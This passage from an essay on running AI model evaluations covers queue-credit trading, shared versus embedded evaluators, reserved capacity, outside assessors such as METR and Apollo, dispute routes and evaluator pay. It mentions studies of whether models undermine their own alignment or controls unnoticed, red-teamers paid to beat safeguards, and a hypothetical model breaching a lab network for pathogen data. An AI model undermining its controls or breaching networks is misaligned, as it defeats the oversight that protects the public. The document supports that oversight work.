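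The most important difference is that an evaluation can stop the buyer's release. Food banks want food and sensor researchers want sensors, but a model team wants a pass, which the laboratory can't sell. An early slot is still valuable to a team whose model fails, because it can start repairs sooner. But a laboratory can't promise release in the way that Cassini promised a flight to everyone who delivered on time and within budget. It can promise only that a team that delivers its checkpoint on time will get its test.

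### A credit scheme for the three teams

A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by letting teams trade only their places in the queue. In one hypothetical scheme, the evaluators first decide how long each test will take and what it will include, then draw lots for the starting order. Each team gets 100 credits every six months and can't exchange them for money or use them to shorten a test. Teams next to each other in the queue may swap places for an agreed number of credits.

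Only teams next to each other in the queue can swap, because other trades affect the teams in between. If the order is C, B, A and A buys C's place, B has to wait for A's four-week test instead of C's two-week one, and loses $30 million because of a deal it had no part in. When two neighbours swap, everyone else finishes on the same day as before.

Suppose the draw gives the order A, B, C, which costs $403 million in total. B would save $60 million by moving ahead of A, and A would lose $40 million, so any price between 40 and 60 credits benefits both if they value a credit at $1 million. They agree on 50. C then pays A 88 credits to swap places, a price between A's loss of $80 million and C's saving of $96 million. The order is now B, C, A, and the total cost has fallen to $367 million.

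| Team | Change in release date | Change in delay cost | Credits paid or received | Net gain, at $1 million a credit | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 weeks later | $120 million more | Receives 138 | $18 million | 238 |
| B | 4 weeks earlier | $60 million less | Pays 50 | $10 million | 50 |
| C | 4 weeks earlier | $96 million less | Pays 88 | $8 million | 12 |

All three teams are better off, and no executive has to judge whose launch is most urgent. But the teams have to reach these deals without knowing one another's true costs. If A claims a week's delay costs it $65 million and won't accept less, B will refuse to pay and the company will lose the $20 million the swap would have saved. With 100 bidders, A would have competitors, but here it is the only seller. The broker could propose a price based on past sales forecasts, but a team could still turn it down.

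Credits may also accumulate with one team. A's frontier model needs a long test, so other teams will often give A credits to go ahead of it. If A always sells its place and never needs to buy one, the credits become useless to it and it will stop accepting them. Cassini's exchange suggests letting teams offer other things instead. C could lend A some computing power for a month, which A would probably value more than another credit.

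C has the opposite problem. It has 12 credits left and needs at least 80 to pass A again. If the same three teams met in the same order before the next allowance, C would have to wait behind A, which would cost the company $16 million. The next 100 credits would solve this, unless A had saved enough by then to buy any place.

Making all unused credits expire after six months would limit A's savings but encourage waste. Suppose the order is B, C, A and C still has 100 credits on the last day before they expire. C might offer all of them to go ahead of B and gain one week, worth $24 million. If B had just received a new allowance valid for six months, it would accept, even though the swap would delay it by two weeks and cost it $30 million. The trade would suit both teams but leave the company $6 million worse off. A smaller tax on savings, as AuYoung and colleagues proposed, would reduce both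 problems without eliminating either.

The risk of overruns also changes the prices. By letting B go first, A takes the risk that B's test will run long. If there is a one-in-five chance of two extra weeks, A's expected loss rises by $16 million and it will want at least 56 credits. B no longer risks being delayed by A's test. If that risk is the same, moving ahead is worth $66 million to B, so the two can still make a deal. But neither team knows these chances as well as the evaluators do, and a team that expects trouble with its own model has a reason to keep quiet about it until the trade is complete.

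Before trading starts, the evaluators should therefore publish their own estimate of how likely each test is to overrun. They should also refuse any swap that would leave a team too little time for its full test before launch, unless the team agrees to delay the launch.

A model that fails will need a second test. The team should get that slot at no charge, for the same reason that it should not be charged for extra investigation, and the laboratory should decide in advance where repeat tests go in the queue. Putting them at the front rewards a team that submits a careless first version, because it gets a second early slot free. Putting them at the back means a team that has just fixed a serious fault might wait seven weeks to find out whether the repair works. A sensible compromise is to test the repair alone as soon as the current test ends, and send the model to the back only if the team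 has changed something else.

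## Who controls the evaluators and what is reserved for them

Every rule so far applies when the model teams share one group of evaluators. A laboratory could instead give each model team its own evaluators, who would work for that team's manager and test only that team's models. Teams would no longer argue about who goes first, but each would have its own queue, which is usually slower than a shared one.

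### One queue or two

Suppose two model teams have one evaluator each. As in the earlier queue formula, models arrive at random, each team submits 0.4 a week, and tests average two weeks. Each evaluator is busy 80% of the time, and a model takes 10 weeks to get through. If the evaluators share one queue, and whoever finishes first takes the next model, the average time becomes:

T = S / (1 − ρ²) = 2 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 5.6 weeks

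The evaluators are just as busy as before, and 71% of models still have to wait because both evaluators are busy when they arrive, compared with 80% when each team has its own evaluator. But the models that wait do so for five weeks on average instead of ten, because either evaluator can take them. With separate queues, about a quarter of the time one evaluator is idle while a model waits for the other.

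This works only if the evaluators can do each other's jobs, so a laboratory should pool biologists with biologists.

The advantage of a shared queue is also easy to lose, because when evaluators are this busy, slightly shorter tests greatly reduce waiting. If an evaluator who works with only one team knows its models well enough to finish a test in 1.72 weeks instead of two, separate queues also take 5.6 weeks. The test is then only 14% shorter, a difference of less than a day and a half of work.

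### What evaluators learn inside a model team

A saving of a day and a half is plausible. An evaluator who sits with a model team knows which scaffold gets the best performance from the model, hears about new training methods before the team has to describe them on a form, and can prepare tests while the model is still training.

Early involvement may also catch problems that a later test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was arguing for outside evaluators and would benefit from wider access, but the argument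 applies equally to a laboratory's own staff.

The main objection is that these evaluators would lack independence. If the manager who wants to launch a model also decides an evaluator's pay and promotion, the evaluator has a reason to stop looking for problems. Even without pressure, people who help to build a model for months may come to share its builders' assumptions. A manager could also reassign the evaluator to training work in a busy week. And if each team designs its own tests, nobody can easily compare the models.

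A laboratory can get much of both benefits by having evaluators sit with a model team but report to a central group, which sets their pay and can reassign them. If this shortens tests by the same 14% and the evaluators still share a queue, a model takes about 3.3 weeks on average. A second evaluator who has not worked with the team should check the findings to keep them independent. If that check takes two days, the average rises to about 7.6 weeks, so the laboratory would need to keep the checks short or hire someone to do them.

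### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams took over areas including biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

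OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added this response on 18 August and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

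Both accounts describe work divided by subject under separate leaders, but they differ on whether the people involved still form a team. In OpenAI's account, one executive above the leaders can compare their findings and resolve their competing requests for shared staff. Constantin worries that no single team now has a complete view.

The pooling calculation suggests that dividing evaluators by subject adds little delay, because biologists and cyber testers could not replace each other anyway. The delay is longer if the teams also divide the engineers who build test software for every subject. A greater danger is that nobody will investigate a risk that crosses subjects, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's network to obtain data on pathogens.

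OpenAI says the subject leaders report to the head of safety. If so, the reorganisation differs from placing evaluators inside model teams. Neither account shows that OpenAI put its evaluators under managers responsible for launching models.

### Capacity that a launch cannot take

A model team that is behind schedule may want the evaluators' time or computers, wherever the evaluators are placed in the organization. Reserved capacity is the staff, computing power or time that a laboratory sets aside for evaluation and model teams cannot claim.

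In the single-queue example, raising the share of time evaluators are busy from 80% to 90% would double the average time from 10 weeks to 20. The increase is equivalent to only half a day a week for each evaluator, and a manager might reasonably want that time for an urgent launch, since a reserve looks wasteful in most weeks.

Lending the reserve does no harm if the evaluators can get it back immediately. Computers can usually be reassigned quickly. In Kueue, for example, a team can reclaim quota that others have borrowed. People are harder to recall, because an engineer who is halfway through fixing a training run will not want to leave it when a test gives a worrying result, and the engineer's temporary manager will be even more reluctant to let them go.

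A reserve also fails if nobody measures it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, over the next four years. It dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, after both team leaders left. That month, Fortune reported that the team's share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, had said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

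OpenAI could have disputed almost any measurement of whether it kept that promise. The promise did not specify whether the team would get equal amounts of computing power each year or most of it at the end. It also referred to a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the company kept buying more. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every year, an amount that is 20% of the total in the first year is 2.5% in the fourth.

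Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that 5 to 10% of the company's computing power had moved to safety work. This is stronger evidence than a promise would be, but outsiders can't check it. The figure covers safety work in general, so it doesn't show how much the evaluators received.

Safety research can compete with evaluation for the same reserve. If a laboratory sets aside 10% of its computers for safety and one large alignment experiment uses nine-tenths of that reserve, evaluators have 1% of the laboratory's computers left. Successful safety research also creates work for evaluators, because somebody has to test each new filter or monitor before the laboratory relies on it.

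A laboratory therefore needs a separate reserve for evaluation, measured in units that suit each resource. For example, it might set aside 120 hours of biologists' time a month and a fixed number of secure test environments. A monthly record of the hours used, lent and refused would show whether the laboratory had kept the reserve for evaluation. In months with no model waiting, the evaluators could spend the hours building new tests or fully evaluating a randomly chosen model from the light tier.

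### Anthropic's reassigned staff and delayed training

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One step was to move more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. They came from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining (the first stage of training) and inference (running finished models), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that they included some of the company's senior technical leaders.

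This is a large commitment to safety, but only part of it will probably help evaluators. Monitoring and safeguards work overlaps with evaluation, but much security work does not. People who have trained models could become very good evaluators. The transfers also have to last. Most of the product engineers Anthropic moved to security in the spring had returned to their old work by early summer, but it moved the earlier dozens from the training teams indefinitely.

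Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had caused the delay. The company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Evaluators could use the six weeks to clear a backlog or build harder tests. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time.

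Nobody outside the company can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a software developer, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The developer believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

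### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use it sooner for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

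The two-week wait is the closest public example of reserved calendar time. A laboratory's own researchers may want a new model even more urgently than its customers do, but during the wait they have no reason to hurry the evaluators. METR had the same amount of time, ten business days, to assess Opus 5.5 and called its assessment preliminary. Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and some expert work, but probably too short for a large uplift trial.

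The evaluators also have to be free when training ends. In the single-queue example, with evaluators busy 80% of the time, only 18% of models would finish testing within 14 days of arriving, about 58% within 60 days and 72% within 90. A frontier model would probably finish sooner, because managers know roughly when it is coming and can move it up the queue. But unless they keep evaluators free for those two weeks, the wait could end before testing starts.

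Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The boundary is hard to draw because a model that writes better research software could speed up capabilities research as well as alignment experiments. Evaluators could check a random sample of the model's uses during the wait, but that would use some of the time the rule gives them.

### Outside assessors have their own queue

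Outside assessors can add staff that a laboratory lacks, but they are also scarce. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of the models METR has assessed, with nine entries for 2025 and only two for 2026 up to Opus 5.5 in September. METR had also begun to assess whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at several developers, in an exercise designed to repeat at intervals instead of at each release. This uses METR's staff efficiently, but a model released between two reports may get no separate assessment.

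In the autumn of 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR then agreed to work inside OpenAI. Its researchers have less time for other laboratories while they work at one, so a company can delay a competitor's assessment without knowing it. No manager oversees both companies and can rank their requests.

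On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors published further terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Size of the work | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold some information |
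| METR | One assessment, with a second under discussion | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

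Under these agreements, the assessors will check training, monitoring and the tests themselves, which may improve every later evaluation. But none of the agreements is mainly about clearing a particular model for release, so a laboratory with three models awaiting release should not count the assessors as extra evaluators.

### How much access is enough

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements and OpenAI's choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements fell well short of that promise. The pilots are brief, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. He also objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

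The assessors' own terms support much of this. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who often point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

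The assessors also have protections. Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By 4 December, however, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

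Wider access would not be enough without more people to use it. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, with a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If OpenAI opened every Slack channel to a team of six, the team still couldn't read everything, but the team, rather than OpenAI, would choose what to read.

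Mowshowitz sees the same difficulty at other laboratories. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, partly because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. That is a fair reason to restrict access to some code, but it hardly justifies restricting questions about whether staff followed a safety procedure.

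### Who settles a dispute

If teams A and C disagree about who goes first, an executive responsible for both products can decide, because the company's money is at stake. If A wants to skip a week of testing that the evaluators consider necessary, public safety is also at stake, so the decision should go to someone who has no launch target and does not report to anyone on the model team.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. A laboratory's own evaluators could use a similar route for disputes about how deeply to evaluate a model, so that a manager could not stop a complaint from reaching the board.

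The committee may not be fully independent. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), from a campaign critical of the company, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the for-profit company's board. Those nine have a duty to care about its profits, although they are further from any single launch than a product executive is.

A board committee would also be too slow to decide the order of the queue. In the invented example, a week-long dispute at the front of the queue costs $79 million if all three teams are waiting. The evaluators should therefore start on another team's model during the dispute, and someone should have to settle it within a few days.

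If nobody decides in time, the disputed model should stay unreleased. Evaluators could abuse this rule by stalling, which would cost the company money. But if the model were released by default, the model team could get its way by stalling, and the company might not be able to undo any harm the model caused.

### Should evaluators gain from a release?

A bonus for launching on time would give evaluators the same incentives as the model team. Shares in the company are less clearly a problem, because they lose value if a dangerous model ruins the company.

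Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of shares and a launch would raise their price by 2%, a gain of $20,000. If the model has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that makes the shares worthless, the evaluator's expected loss is about $1,000. The evaluator gains financially from approving the model until the chance of such an accident reaches about 2%, which is far too high for an accident that could kill thousands of people. The shares give the evaluator a financial reason to consider the company's losses, but not anyone else's.

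A delay doesn't always lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved.

A laboratory could pay evaluators entirely in cash, or give them shares that they can't sell for several years, by which time more of the faults they missed would have come to light. Cash removes the conflict of interest more completely, but the pay would have to be generous, because the specialists the evaluation group most needs may move to a model team if they see colleagues getting rich from shares.

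Red-teamers may need an incentive in the opposite direction. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose red-teamers try to make the estimated risk as high as they can. The developer pays or otherwise rewards them for showing that they can get past its safeguards. Unmotivated testers would find fewer weaknesses than a determined attacker, making the safeguards look stronger than they are.

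Paying evaluators for each fault would also lead them to spend more time on the model with the most faults than on the one that could do the most harm, and they might report one weakness as five. The laboratory should set the hours for each model first, then base any reward on how serious the faults are, as judged by someone who receives no part of the reward.

METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by taking no payment for their assessments, although the companies supply computing power. Both evaluators still need a laboratory's permission to return. Goodfire's position is more commercial, and Mowshowitz thinks its agreement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused.

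Fear of losing their jobs could influence evaluators more than any bonus. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals will make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified. A laboratory could reduce that fear by requiring its board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of any evaluator.
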